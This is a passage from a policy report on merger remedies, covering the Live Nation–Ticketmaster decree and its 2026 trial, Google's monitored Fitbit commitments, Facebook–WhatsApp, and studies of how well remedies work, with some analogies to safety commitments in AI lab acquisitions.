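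The parties also specified that withholding a single concert was enough for a violation, and that the government did not have to identify which shows a venue had lost. The department insisted that the original wording had always been clear and that it was only removing doubt, though it had written that wording and had reason to defend it.

The department would choose a monitoring trustee, subject to the court's approval. Live Nation had to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and report potential violations within seven days of learning of them. At the start of every ticketing negotiation, it had to send the venue a copy of the decree and a letter encouraging the venue to report violations to the department. The letter waived any contract term that would have required the venue to tell Live Nation about the report. This was a sensible attempt to get venues to speak up, but it could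 not remove their fear of losing future concerts.

Live Nation agreed to make violations easier to prove. The department would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, rather than meet the "clear and convincing evidence" standard normally required for civil contempt. It could bring a case up to four years after the decree ended. Live Nation also paid $3 million toward the cost of the investigation. The department chose a new term running to the end of 2025 because most ticketing contracts last three to five years and it wanted at least one full cycle free of threats.

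Finally, Live Nation would pay $1 million for each violation. This penalty was automatic only in that the amount was fixed. The department still had to prove the violation, but it no longer had to prove how much harm the violation had done. The parties counted violations by venue and contracting cycle, so a dozen threats to the same arena during one negotiation would apparently count as one violation.

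AEG puts Live Nation's 2025 revenue at more than $25 billion, or about $1 million every 20 minutes.

### The second lawsuit

The amended decree still had 19 months to run when the department and a large group of states sued Live Nation again in May 2024, this time accusing it of illegal monopoly. The complaint, as summarized in Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*, alleged that Live Nation controlled about 60% of concert promotion at major US venues and 60 of the top 100 amphitheaters, and that Ticketmaster handled at least 80% of major concert venues' ticketing. After 14 years of conduct rules, the department evidently no longer believed they worked, and the plaintiffs asked the court to make Live Nation sell Ticketmaster.

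The Justice Department changed its position in March 2026, one week into the trial, and signed a settlement under which Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster and accept another eight years of conduct rules. Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) lists the other main terms, which include a 15% cap on service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheaters, a four-year limit on new exclusive ticketing contracts and a $280 million fund for states' claims. Live Nation would also give up 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheaters, according to MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026).

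| | 2010 decree | 2020 amendment | Proposed 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Extended to the end of 2025 | Eight more years |
| Outside monitor | None | Yes | Yes, with the same monitor expected to stay |
| Fixed penalty per violation | None | $1 million | $5 million |
| Structural terms | Sale of Paciolan, software license to AEG | None added | End of 13 exclusive booking agreements |

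Before approving the settlement, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, must decide under the Tunney Act whether it is in the public interest. One issue is how the parties reached it. Neumeister (2026), in *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*, reports that the president and Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, discussed the lawsuit in February, weeks before the department settled. Live Nation's lawyers told the court that the two men had not discussed "substantive terms". A company that can take its case to the president has a way around the officials who enforce its decree, though the conversation does not prove that the White House dictated the deal.

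According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, the department argues that the settlement will help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. The department may well be right about the speed.

Most of the states refused to join the settlement and continued with the trial. On April 15 the jury found against Live Nation on every count, including monopolizing ticketing at major concert venues and forcing artists who wanted to perform in its large amphitheaters to use its promotion services. It also found that Ticketmaster had overcharged fans by an average of $1.72 a ticket. Neumeister notes that this finding covers buyers in 22 states.

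The states could do this because they were plaintiffs in their own right, with their own lawyers and claims. If the department had been the only plaintiff, the case would have ended in March without a verdict. Anyone writing a safety condition should want a second enforcer independent of the first, since an agency can stop pursuing a case halfway through a trial.

The jury's figure for overcharges, $1.72 a ticket, is also a better yardstick for the penalties than total revenue. At that rate, overcharges reach the old $1 million penalty after about 580,000 tickets, or nearly 50 sold-out concerts at a 12,000-seat arena. A busy arena might hold that many in about a year, and AEG puts the average exclusive contract at 5.6 years, so the old penalty was small even compared with the overcharges from a single contract. Reaching the new $5 million penalty takes about 240 such concerts, so AEG probably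 goes too far when it dismisses that penalty as too small to matter. But AEG has a point about incentives, because when Live Nation punishes one arena it also frightens others, and the penalty is based on only the one.

### The position in December 2026

In July, Live Nation asked Subramanian to throw out the verdict, arguing that the states had not proved economic harm to venues and that emotion had swayed the jury, as Houghton reported in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict* (2026). The two sides were still sending him new court rulings in the autumn, according to Law360's *Live Nation Cites 2nd Circ. Eyewear Ruling In Fighting Verdict*. As of late November, he had not ruled on that request or on the federal settlement.

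If the verdict survives, Subramanian will hold a separate trial on remedies without a jury, in February 2027 at the earliest. In a May filing for the group, the New York State Attorney General (2026) asked for the sale of Ticketmaster and of enough amphitheaters to end Live Nation's monopoly. The states also want a new monitor with real-time access to the company's internal communications and its negotiations with venues, which would be a big improvement on waiting for venues to complain. Live Nation plans to appeal, and Houghton expects litigation over any breakup order to last into 2028, 18 years after the merger.

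### Bad drafting or a bad merger?

One explanation is that the government wrote a poor decree in 2010. The ban depended on motive, a key definition was open to dispute, and the decree included no monitor or fixed penalty. These faults help explain why nearly eight years passed between the first threats at Venue E and the department's return to court.

They explain less convincingly why Live Nation's executives made the threats. According to the department, a Ticketmaster vice president told Venue B that if it switched, "you won't see any Live Nation shows." No plausible reading of the 2010 decree permitted such a threat.

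The 2020 amendment fixed most of the drafting faults, so it offers a rough test of whether they were the main problem. If they were, venues should have become noticeably less afraid of retaliation. Trial testimony that AEG cites suggests they did not. The Barclays Center hosted fewer Live Nation shows after it switched to the ticketing company SeatGeek, and the number recovered after it switched back. SeatGeek began offering venues "retaliation insurance", which suggests that they still did not trust the decree to protect them. The test is imperfect because the pandemic closed most venues within weeks of the amendment and disrupted bookings for a long time afterwards. The jury's verdict does not settle the matter either, because the jury was deciding whether Live Nation had broken monopoly law, not whether it had disobeyed the decree.

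The other explanation is that the department should have blocked the merger. The Progressive Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that favors a breakup, argues that conduct rules left Live Nation with the ability and the incentive to shut out rival ticketing companies. The department had predicted this harm in its 2010 complaint, before any violations occurred.

If rivals had mainly lacked good technology, AEG's license to a copy of Ticketmaster's software should have helped. But AEG says that AXS has not won a single contract since the merger at an NBA or NHL arena outside AEG's own group, and it blames venues' fear of losing Live Nation concerts. Rapino's admission at the trial that "duct tape" was holding Ticketmaster's technology together weakens Live Nation's long-standing argument that its rivals' products are worse.

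Blocking the merger would not have created a competitive market, though. Ticketmaster dominated ticketing long before 2010, when it had exclusive contracts but no concerts to withhold, and the Progressive Policy Institute accepts that an independent Ticketmaster with 80% of the market would still leave venues little choice. Its large market share is therefore weak evidence that the merger was a mistake. The threats are much stronger evidence, because a separate Ticketmaster could not have promised or withheld Live Nation's shows.

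On balance, the merger explains the threats better than the decree's drafting does, though the drafting better explains why they went unpunished for so long. An AI company that buys a lab will have a similar incentive to break its safety commitments if its profits depend on releasing models early, and careful wording will not remove that incentive.

Even 17 years after the merger, a court could still order Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster, because Ticketmaster remains a recognizable business with its own contracts and systems. DeepMind's researchers have been building models jointly with Google's since 2023, so it is hard to see what a judge could now order Google to sell.

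## Google–Fitbit and Facebook–WhatsApp: data promises with and without a monitoring trustee

Users of an app usually don't know where the company sends their data, so they can't report a breach. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the companies promised to respect users' privacy but gave no outsider the access needed to check. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, it gave the European Commission binding promises about health data and had to pay an independent firm to inspect its systems. A skipped safety test would be about as hard for outsiders to notice as misused data, so the Fitbit arrangement is a useful model for monitoring an AI lab.

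### What WhatsApp told its users

When Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, WhatsApp assured users that nothing would change for them and that ads would not interrupt their messages. A month later, its co-founder Jan Koum listed data that WhatsApp did not collect, including email addresses, birthdays and GPS locations, and wrote, "We really have no plans to change that" (quoted in Techweez, 2014). Under British takeover rules, this would be only an intention statement, and Koum was about to give Facebook control of WhatsApp's plans.

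In April Jessica Rich, the FTC's head of consumer protection, wrote to both companies. According to the FTC, she warned that breaking WhatsApp's privacy promises could violate the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and perhaps also a 2011 settlement over Facebook's earlier privacy failures. She also said the companies would need users' affirmative consent before making material changes to how they used data they had already collected. The FTC's power to act against broken privacy promises is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can enforce a public pledge.

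For data collected later, the letter only recommended letting users opt out. Techweez mistakenly reported this as a requirement, which matters because a growing messaging service will collect most of its data in the future. The letter was a warning about existing law and attached no new terms to the deal, although PhoneArena's *FTC approves Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp* presented it as part of the approval. The FTC said its staff would keep monitoring both companies, but it had no special right to inspect their systems.

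In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the use of their data for advertising, which seems inconsistent with affirmative consent. Privacy groups including EPIC (2016) complained to the FTC, but the agency never announced a case over the change. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the earlier settlement through other conduct.

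WhatsApp's founders also had a private safeguard. Co-founder Brian Acton told Forbes in 2018 that their contracts let them collect all their remaining shares at once if Facebook began "implementing" ways to make money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such ideas. He left without suing and gave up about $850 million. Even if he had sued and won, Facebook could have given him the shares and continued with its plans, because the clause gave him no power to stop them.

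### What the €110 million fine punished

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers that affect Europe, approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp without conditions in October 2014. During the review, Facebook told the Commission in its merger notification, and again in reply to a question, that reliable automatic matching of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts was impossible.

The 2016 announcement led the Commission to re-examine those answers. It found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this, and it fined the company for giving misleading information, at least negligently (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

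The Commission fined Facebook for giving inaccurate answers in 2014, not for linking the accounts, because Facebook had never committed to keep them apart. If its engineers had not worked out how to match accounts until 2015, those answers would have been true and the Commission would have had no grounds for this fine, but users would have lost the same privacy.

The approval also stood, because the Commission had concluded in 2014 that competition would not suffer even if matching were possible. The fine, reduced because Facebook cooperated, was about 0.6% of the purchase price. Merger law capped fines for misleading information at 1% of a company's annual turnover, so the fine could not have been very large compared with a $19 billion deal.

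A regulator reviewing the sale of an AI lab could still use this power. If it asks the buyer in writing whether a model can do something dangerous, it can penalize a false answer. For the buyer's future conduct, the regulator needs a binding commitment, since a buyer that describes its plans honestly can later change them.

### What Google promised about Fitbit

Google announced the $2.1 billion Fitbit deal in November 2019 and said it would not use Fitbit's health data for advertising. *EC ‘no option’ but to approve Google’s acquisition of Fitbit* (Edwards, 2021) reports that Fitbit held such data on 27 million people. This time the European Commission wanted more than a statement. It approved the purchase in December 2020, subject to commitments that its *Case M.9660* (2020) sets out in full.

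The main commitment turned the advertising pledge into a legal duty for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which for this purpose included the UK. Google also had to keep health data that moved into Google accounts in a separate store, which the European Commission (2020) called a "data silo" in its press release. Both staff and Google services needed approval to access this data. For each staff member, Google had to record the person's name, role and reason for access, and confirm that the person did not work in a reporting line related to advertising. The advertising ban also applied if Google knowingly sent the data to another company in order to get it back for advertising.

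The ban is narrow. Google staff with access may use the data for research and product improvement, and services such as Maps and YouTube may use it if the user agrees. Users outside the EEA and the UK have no rights under the ban and must rely on Google's public pledge.

The Fitbit commitment defines the protected data well. It covers data from any consumer wristband or watch that Fitbit or Google makes, under any brand, and from any successor to their health apps, so it still applied when Google renamed the Fitbit app Google Health in May 2026. A promise about "DeepMind's technology" may have been much harder to apply after DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

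Google made two other commitments to protect competitors. Watches from other manufacturers must be able to connect to Android phones, show notifications and use other core functions on the same terms as Google's own. Other companies' health apps must have free access to a list of Fitbit data types if the user consents. When Google or Fitbit offers its users a new type of data, Google must add it to the list once at least three of the five largest rival device makers give developers an equivalent for free, so the commitment can expand without a new negotiation. A safety condition could similarly require a new kind of test once most leading labs run it.

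The commitments last ten years, until December 2030. In the final year, the Commission can extend the advertising ban and the data silo by up to ten more years if it can justify doing so, but it cannot extend the access promises. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* notes that there will be no solution if the problem persists after the commitments lapse.

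A device maker or app developer that believes Google has wrongly denied it access can start a fast dispute procedure. Google has up to 15 working days to settle the matter, and the monitoring trustee proposes a solution within eight working days. If that fails, the complainant can go to arbitration in London under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The complainant has to produce enough evidence for a plausible case, and then wins unless Google produces evidence to the contrary. The arbitrators can issue a temporary ruling within a month of their appointment and should normally finish within six months.

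This procedure helps complainants much more than the Live Nation decree, which left enforcement to the Justice Department, but it covers only the access promises. A user who suspects that Google is using her heart rate to choose advertisements cannot start arbitration, and even if she could, she would have no evidence. The advertising ban therefore depends heavily on the monitoring trustee.

### How the monitoring trustee works

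Google had four weeks from the decision to propose one or more candidates for trustee, along with the full terms of the job and an outline of how the trustee would do it. Candidates had to be independent of both companies, free of conflicts of interest and competent in subjects such as cybersecurity and data protection. If the Commission had rejected them all, Google would have had a week to propose at least two more. If the Commission had rejected those too, it could have imposed its own choice.

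Google also had to appoint the trustee by the day it closed the purchase. The European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* shows that the Commission approved the London branch of the Dutch bank ING as trustee on January 13, 2021. Google closed the deal the next day. Making closing depend on the appointment is useful because it gives the buyer a reason to get a monitor approved quickly.

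Google pays the trustee, ING. The commitments require only that the payment not impede ING's independent work. They protect ING from liability to Google for anything short of gross negligence, recklessness or bad faith. This protection matters because a monitor that feared a lawsuit might soften its reports.

In return, ING gets access to any records, managers, staff, sites and technical information it reasonably needs, except legally privileged documents. Every six months it must audit a set of minimum points. For example, it compares the list of people who entered the data store with the approval records, and checks that each record gives a reason unrelated to advertising. Google produces those lists, so ING must also assess how Google generates them. Otherwise, ING could audit incomplete logs for ten years without detecting access by the advertising department.

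A bank that can supervise the sale of a factory may lack the expertise to inspect a data center, so the commitments require the trustee to hire a technical expert at Google's expense. Google can object to a candidate only on reasonable grounds, and the Commission can overrule its objection. Only the trustee may give the expert instructions. Sentinel (2021), an American privacy consultancy, announced its appointment as the technical expert that June, almost five months after the deal closed. If it started work only then, the trustee lacked its required expert while Google was setting up the new systems.

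ING reports to the Commission in writing every six months, and promptly if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that Google has failed to comply. It can suggest fixes to Google but cannot order them. It may share its reports with Ireland's data protection regulator.

Google cannot dismiss ING without the Commission's approval. The Commission can require a replacement if ING stops doing the job or develops a conflict of interest, and can keep ING at work until it has handed everything over. DeepMind's health reviewers had no such protection when their panel closed. The government chose Live Nation's monitor directly.

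### Can a monitor stay independent of the company that pays it?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions for the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

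The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. A study of American credit ratings comes closer to isolating that effect. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's between those changes, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's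 started charging companies too.

Neither study concerns merger trustees, who have stronger protection than Gujarat's auditors did. Google cannot drop ING the way a plant could drop a strict auditor the following year. The greater danger is probably that a trustee will be lenient to help win its next appointment. A bank or consultancy that wants more trustee work needs another company to propose it, and companies are unlikely to propose a firm known for finding breaches. The firm also needs the Commission's approval, which it might lose by missing a breach, but missed breaches are hard to discover.

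The Commission could cheaply reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the trustee itself and paying it from a fund the merged company pays into. It could also hire a second firm to repeat a few audits without warning, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors for AI labs have the same conflict.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Fitbit decision divides Google's promises into conditions and obligations. The advertising ban, the data silo and the access promises are conditions. If Google fails to meet a condition, the approval no longer applies, and the Commission can order the companies to separate under EU merger law. The rules about the trustee are mostly obligations. If Google breaches an obligation, the Commission can revoke the approval.

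In either case the Commission can also impose fines of up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was $350 billion, so the ceiling would be about $35 billion, more than 16 times what Google paid for Fitbit. To force a company to comply with an obligation, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly $48 million for Alphabet.

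Separating the companies has become less realistic as Google has absorbed Fitbit's accounts and app. But the potential fines are large enough to deter, even though the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. A one in twenty chance of a $35 billion fine has an expected cost of $1.75 billion, and Google would struggle to earn that much from advertisements based on Europeans' step counts. Live Nation's $1 million penalties were far smaller. Detection is therefore more likely than punishment to be the weakest part of the Fitbit system.

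### Why Australia refused similar promises

Google offered Australia a comparable package. The contents page of Google's *Undertaking to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) lists a monitoring trustee and a dispute procedure. A court could have enforced the promises, but the Australian regulator, the ACCC, rejected them five days after the European approval.

Its chair, Rod Sims, was not satisfied that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce long-term promises about conduct in such a complex and fast-changing industry. He acknowledged that only a small part of either company's business was in Australia. The regulator also worried that Google would squeeze out rival watchmakers that depend on Android, and that Fitbit's data would strengthen Google's position in advertising.

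European critics shared the doubts about monitoring. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organization BEUC told Edwards that little was known about how data silos worked in practice, and that leaving them to Google was too risky. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who approved the deal, continued to defend data silos, saying that a silo "lets the companies merge, but keeps their data separate", according to Competition Policy International.

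Sims may well have been right about the difficulty, but his refusal achieved little. Australia's merger review was voluntary at the time, and Google closed the purchase on January 14, 2021, before the review had finished. The ACCC's *Google LLC proposed acquisition of Fitbit Inc* records that the case then became an investigation of a completed merger, with no further updates on the public register. Europeans got promises that might be hard to monitor, while Australians got none through their regulator. A regulator has much less reason to reject a weak safety condition when it cannot block the sale.

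### Nearly six years of confidential reports

By December 2026, ING should have sent the Commission 11 regular reports. None of these reports appears to be public, nor does any breach finding or arbitration award.

This silence could mean that Google complied throughout, that ING found problems that Google quietly fixed, that ING missed something, or that the Commission knew of a breach and chose not to act. The public record would look the same in each case, so Fitbit cannot be counted as either a success or a failure for monitoring trustees.

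There are decent reasons to keep the reports confidential. They presumably describe Google's security systems, and staff may speak more openly to a monitor that will not publish their answers. But the Commission could publish a page a year stating how many access records ING checked, how many errors it found and whether Google had corrected them. Outsiders could then judge much better whether the monitoring works, and the page would reveal very little about Google's systems.

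There is more public evidence about the access promises, because other companies depend on them. In 2026 Google replaced the Fitbit Web API, through which other companies' apps collected Fitbit users' data, with the Google Health API. Google first gave developers until October 30 to move, according to Fitbit's *Developer Blog*, and later extended the deadline to November 2. According to Google's migration guide, every user had to consent again and needed a Google account linked to Google Health.

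For clients of Validic, which passes on data from health devices, this meant getting an outside security assessment that cost $500 to $4,500 and could take up to six weeks, according to the company's *Fitbit Is Becoming Google Health API* (2026). Until they passed, Google limited them to 100 connected users, though in late October it began waiving the limit for clients that had completed an earlier check.

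Most of this was probably allowed. The commitments let Google use a successor connection if it works about as well as the old one, and they expressly permit security assessments at the developer's expense. But Budhraja (2026), writing for the health-data company Sahha, quotes Google as writing in its October release notes that it was "not onboarding new projects at this time". Turning away new projects would be harder to defend if Google did so in Europe, because the promise covers any health app available there that asks for access and meets the requirements.

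Google could rely on a broad exception for steps that improve users' privacy or security. A company that Google turned away could test that argument in arbitration. The trustee should know about the change, since Google has to notify it of new terms of service, but there is no public sign that ING or the Commission has examined the change.

The advertising ban has also become harder for outsiders to assess. At first, data in old Fitbit accounts stayed entirely separate from Google's systems, and only data that users moved to Google accounts went into the silo. *Google Health no longer lets users log in with Fitbit* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google stopped accepting Fitbit logins in September 2026 and said it would delete any data users had not moved. This does not breach the commitments, which anticipated that users would move their accounts. But the only barrier between the remaining data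 and Google's advertising business is now a set of access permissions that Google runs and ING inspects.

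## What studies of past merger remedies found, and how regulators responded

Live Nation's decree failed and Google's Fitbit commitments may be working, but two cases cannot show how often merger conditions work. Competition authorities have reviewed dozens of past mergers to try to find out. They examined whether competition had survived, but their findings on monitors, delays and letting companies carry out their own promises are also useful for safety commitments.

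### Asking the companies how it went

The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), one of the first large studies, examined 96 remedies from 40 mergers that the Commission had approved between 1996 and 2000. Commission staff held 145 interviews with sellers, buyers and trustees to learn what had happened three to five years later. They counted a divestiture, meaning the sale of part of the business, as effective if the sold business was still a viable competitor. They counted a promise to give rivals access to a network or technology as effective if the merged company no longer shut them out. The staff set aside 11 remedies that had proved unnecessary and rated the other 85.

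| Type of remedy | Effective | Partially effective | Ineffective | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a business, or a long-term exclusive license | 36 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Exit from a joint venture | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Access for rivals | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 49 | 20 | 6 | 10 |

Of the remedies in the table, access promises most resemble safety commitments, because the owner has to keep doing something it would rather not do. Only two of the five worked, but one more success would have put their success rate above that of sales, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

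Buyers were still running 94% of the divested businesses, but nearly half of the divested businesses with market-share data had lost share or disappeared. Of the buyers who answered, 88% said they would make the purchase again. A buyer that pays a low price for a weak business can be pleased with the purchase even if its customers end up with less choice.

The FTC's staff used similar methods in 2017 to judge the agency's 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, studying 50 of them in depth. They counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two to three years. *Antitrust on Aisle Five* (Dong, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% met this standard and another 14% were "qualified successes", where competition took longer to recover. The FTC (2017) reported that every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, while divestitures of limited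 packages of assets succeeded less often.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. An earlier FTC study, from 1999, reported that 75% of divestitures had succeeded, but success meant only that the buyer was still operating in the market. In all three studies, officials evaluated their own agency's settlements.

### The dispute over Kwoka's 16%

Prices are a more objective measure than interviews. The economist John Kwoka collected about 50 published studies of completed mergers and compared price changes under different remedies. An effective remedy should leave prices no higher than they would have been without the merger. *Merger Remedies* (Kwoka, 2018) reports that prices rose by an average of 7.2% across all the mergers, 7.1% where the government had required a divestiture and 16.0% where it had relied on conduct rules.

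The 16% figure is weaker evidence against behavioral remedies than it looks, because it comes from so few mergers. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, counts four mergers behind it and six behind the figure for divestitures. Those counts include three cases that Kwoka later agreed did not belong. With only four mergers, one large price increase can determine the average. For example, three increases of 8% and one of 40% would average 16%.

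Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, had set out the main criticisms of Kwoka's work in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Kwoka gave no standard errors, which measure how far an average might be off by chance, so readers could not tell whether the gap between the two remedies was real. He also weighted all estimates equally, although the usual method gives more weight to precise ones. Some of the mergers he studied dated from the 1970s or had been reviewed by other agencies, such as the railroad regulator, which makes them a poor guide to what the FTC does now.

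Kwoka (2017), in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, defended the older cases and said the usual weighting was not feasible for studies of this kind. He acknowledged that some findings rested on few observations. Removing one mistaken case cut the average increase after divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%, but he argued this was still quite different from zero. Vita answered that without standard errors, both numbers might be noise.

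Vita has the stronger argument. He had an interest in defending his employer's settlements, and Kwoka accused the FTC of serving its "parochial interests" in an earlier dispute over oil mergers, but a sample of four is too small regardless of who objects to it. Better statistics also wouldn't change the fact that regulators don't choose remedies at random. If they use conduct rules when there is nothing suitable to sell, those mergers may have been the most dangerous to begin with. Prices might have risen just as much under a different remedy, or more under none. The 16% figure is a reason to examine behavioral remedies more closely, but it doesn't establish their failure rate.

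### Supermarkets that shrank after the sale

A newer and much more rigorous study found that divestitures did badly. Since 1990 the FTC has ordered merging grocery chains to sell more than 600 supermarkets. Dong and colleagues found 448 of them in government employment records and compared each with ten similar stores outside its area that had not been divested. Over five years, employment at the divested stores averaged 31% less than at the comparison stores. More of the divested stores closed, and those that stayed open employed fewer people.

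The FTC's results did not improve with decades of experience. Over five years, employment fell by an average of 28% at stores sold before 2008 and 35% at stores sold later. Financial records from two of the mergers show that sales at the divested stores also fell, by 20% to 30%.

The likely explanation is that the merging companies usually propose which stores to sell and to whom. They will have to compete with those stores afterwards, so they have little reason to offer good ones to a strong rival. The divested stores already had lower sales and profit margins than nearby stores the companies kept. In one sale with several buyers, stores that went to smaller buyers were still selling about a third less a decade later, while those that went to larger buyers gained. The cost of changing owners explains little of this, because remodeling was cheap relative to sales and most of the ordinary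 ownership changes studied had almost no effect.

Employment is not the same as competition, and a smaller store can still keep its neighbor's prices down. Dong and colleagues also cite a study of Dutch supermarkets that judged a divestiture there successful. But the American results suggest that a regulator's work isn't over once the assets have a new owner.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has found mixed results too. The CMA and its predecessors have evaluated 23 merger remedies since 2007, according to its paper in the OECD's *Ex-Post Assessment of Merger Remedies* (2023). The CMA chose them for variety, from divestitures to price controls, so they don't provide a meaningful success rate. In one case, the buyer of an equipment-rental business increased its customers, revenue and profits. In another, the buyer of a package of washroom-service contracts remained much smaller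 than the company it was meant to replace and had yet to make a profit.

In Britain, companies may merge before the CMA has finished its review. In some of the earliest cases, they had combined their operations so thoroughly by the time of the decision that a remedy was effectively impossible. The CMA now routinely orders companies that have already merged to keep their businesses separate while it investigates.

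### Where behavioral remedies did well

The 2017 study's most favorable finding on behavioral remedies concerns vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of production. The FTC reported that its remedies for these mergers, usually rules of conduct, had achieved their goals. For example, when PepsiCo and Coca-Cola bought their largest bottlers in 2010, those bottlers also handled drinks for a rival, Dr Pepper Snapple. The FTC allowed the purchases on condition that the companies keep the rival's confidential plans from staff who could exploit them.

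The study covered only a handful of vertical mergers, and it left out Live Nation because that decree belonged to the Justice Department. The soft-drink rule also had three advantages that a safety commitment may lack: it was narrow, it required Pepsi and Coke to give up little of what they had bought, and it protected a large company that could afford lawyers.

Research on remedies for breaches of competition law, rather than mergers, is less encouraging. A team of lawyers and economists reported on these remedies to the European Commission in 2025. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *How effective have EU antitrust remedies been under Regulation 1/2003* (2025), written by members of the team, they collected every decision in such cases from 2003 to 2022, except those on cartels, and studied a selection closely. According to the summary in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the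 Fix* (2025), companies formally complied with most of the remedies, but fewer than half of the remedies fully restored competition. Structural remedies were rare and generally worked, while authorities often enforced behavioral remedies poorly.

### How American policy changed direction

US policy on merger remedies has shifted back and forth more than the evidence has. In its 2004 guide to merger remedies, the Justice Department strongly preferred structural ones. Its 2011 guide was more favorable to conduct rules, especially for vertical mergers. In November 2017 Makan Delrahim, the new head of its antitrust division, argued that such rules turned a law enforcement agency into a regulator that had to supervise companies' everyday decisions. He withdrew the 2011 guide in 2018, and a 2020 manual again put structural remedies first.

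Delrahim's argument does not depend on Kwoka's numbers. Even if every company obeyed its decree, the department would still need people who understood concert booking or cable television well enough to check compliance. An agency enforcing safety terms would need people who understood AI models, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

Days after his speech, the department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. Time Warner's television unit then offered to arbitrate price disputes with its distributors for seven years. The judge took the offer into account, and the department lost. A conduct promise had helped the merger through despite his policy, and the department had no consent decree to enforce.

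Under President Biden, the agencies became skeptical of settlements, including divestitures. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said in a speech that "merger remedies short of blocking a transaction too often miss the mark" (quoted in Kwoka, *Revisiting Structural Remedies*). *Fix It or Forget It*, by Kwoka and Waller, proposed a policy close to Kanter's, under which agencies would reject all conduct remedies and accept only limited divestitures that the companies had committed to before filing for approval.

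Kanter's division publicly settled only one merger case. The FTC was less strict in practice. *Room for Agreement* (Williams, Lee and Marquiss, 2023) found that it accepted divestitures at a significantly higher rate than the division did. The FTC also often required companies that settled to get its approval for certain later purchases.

Companies responded by designing their own remedies and defending them in court. Morrison and colleagues describe how UnitedHealth did this in 2022, when a judge accepted its offer to sell an overlapping business. In early 2025 another judge let the mattress maker Tempur Sealy buy a retail chain, relying partly on its promises to keep buying from other mattress suppliers. An agency that refuses to negotiate may therefore end up with a promise it didn't help draft. Australia had a similar experience when it turned down Google's commitments on Fitbit.

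### Settlements return

The turn toward structural remedies has partly reversed. Since 2025 the US agencies have settled far more merger cases, and some of those settlements include behavioral remedies. *Beyond Divestitures* (Terra, Travers and Zhu, 2026) reports that the second Trump administration had resolved 16 merger investigations with remedies by June 2026. Structural remedies are still the usual choice. A&O Shearman's *Back On Track* counts ten US consent decrees in 2025, of which seven were purely structural, two were mixed and one was purely behavioral.

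The $35 billion merger of Synopsys and Ansys, which both make engineering software, was the most conventional. The FTC required them to sell three sets of design tools to Keysight, a company that already served many of the same customers.

The remedy for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper, a rival maker of wireless networks, was harder to classify. In June 2025, shortly before trial, the companies agreed to sell one of HPE's networking businesses and to auction a license to the source code of a Juniper product. The Justice Department presented the remedy as structural, but Morrison and colleagues note that some observers thought the license looked more like a behavioral remedy. That view has merit if the winning bidder depends on the merged company for help with the code.

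As with Live Nation, a judge had to review the HPE settlement under the Tunney Act. The companies closed the deal within days of settling, long before the review ended. In July the department dismissed two senior antitrust officials, and one of them, Roger Alford, later alleged that lobbyists had influenced the outcome. That November the judge, Casey Pitts, let a group of state attorneys general take part in the review. Nobody else in the case had a reason to argue against the settlement, since the department and the companies both wanted it approved. But a judge in a Tunney Act review can only refuse to approve the settlement, not order the companies to separate.

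The FTC's settlement with the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic is the most interesting for AI. It is purely behavioral and bars the groups from making agreements that steer advertisers' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Politics is an unusual subject for a merger order, but the FTC connected it to competition by arguing that the merger would leave fewer large agencies, which could then coordinate more easily.

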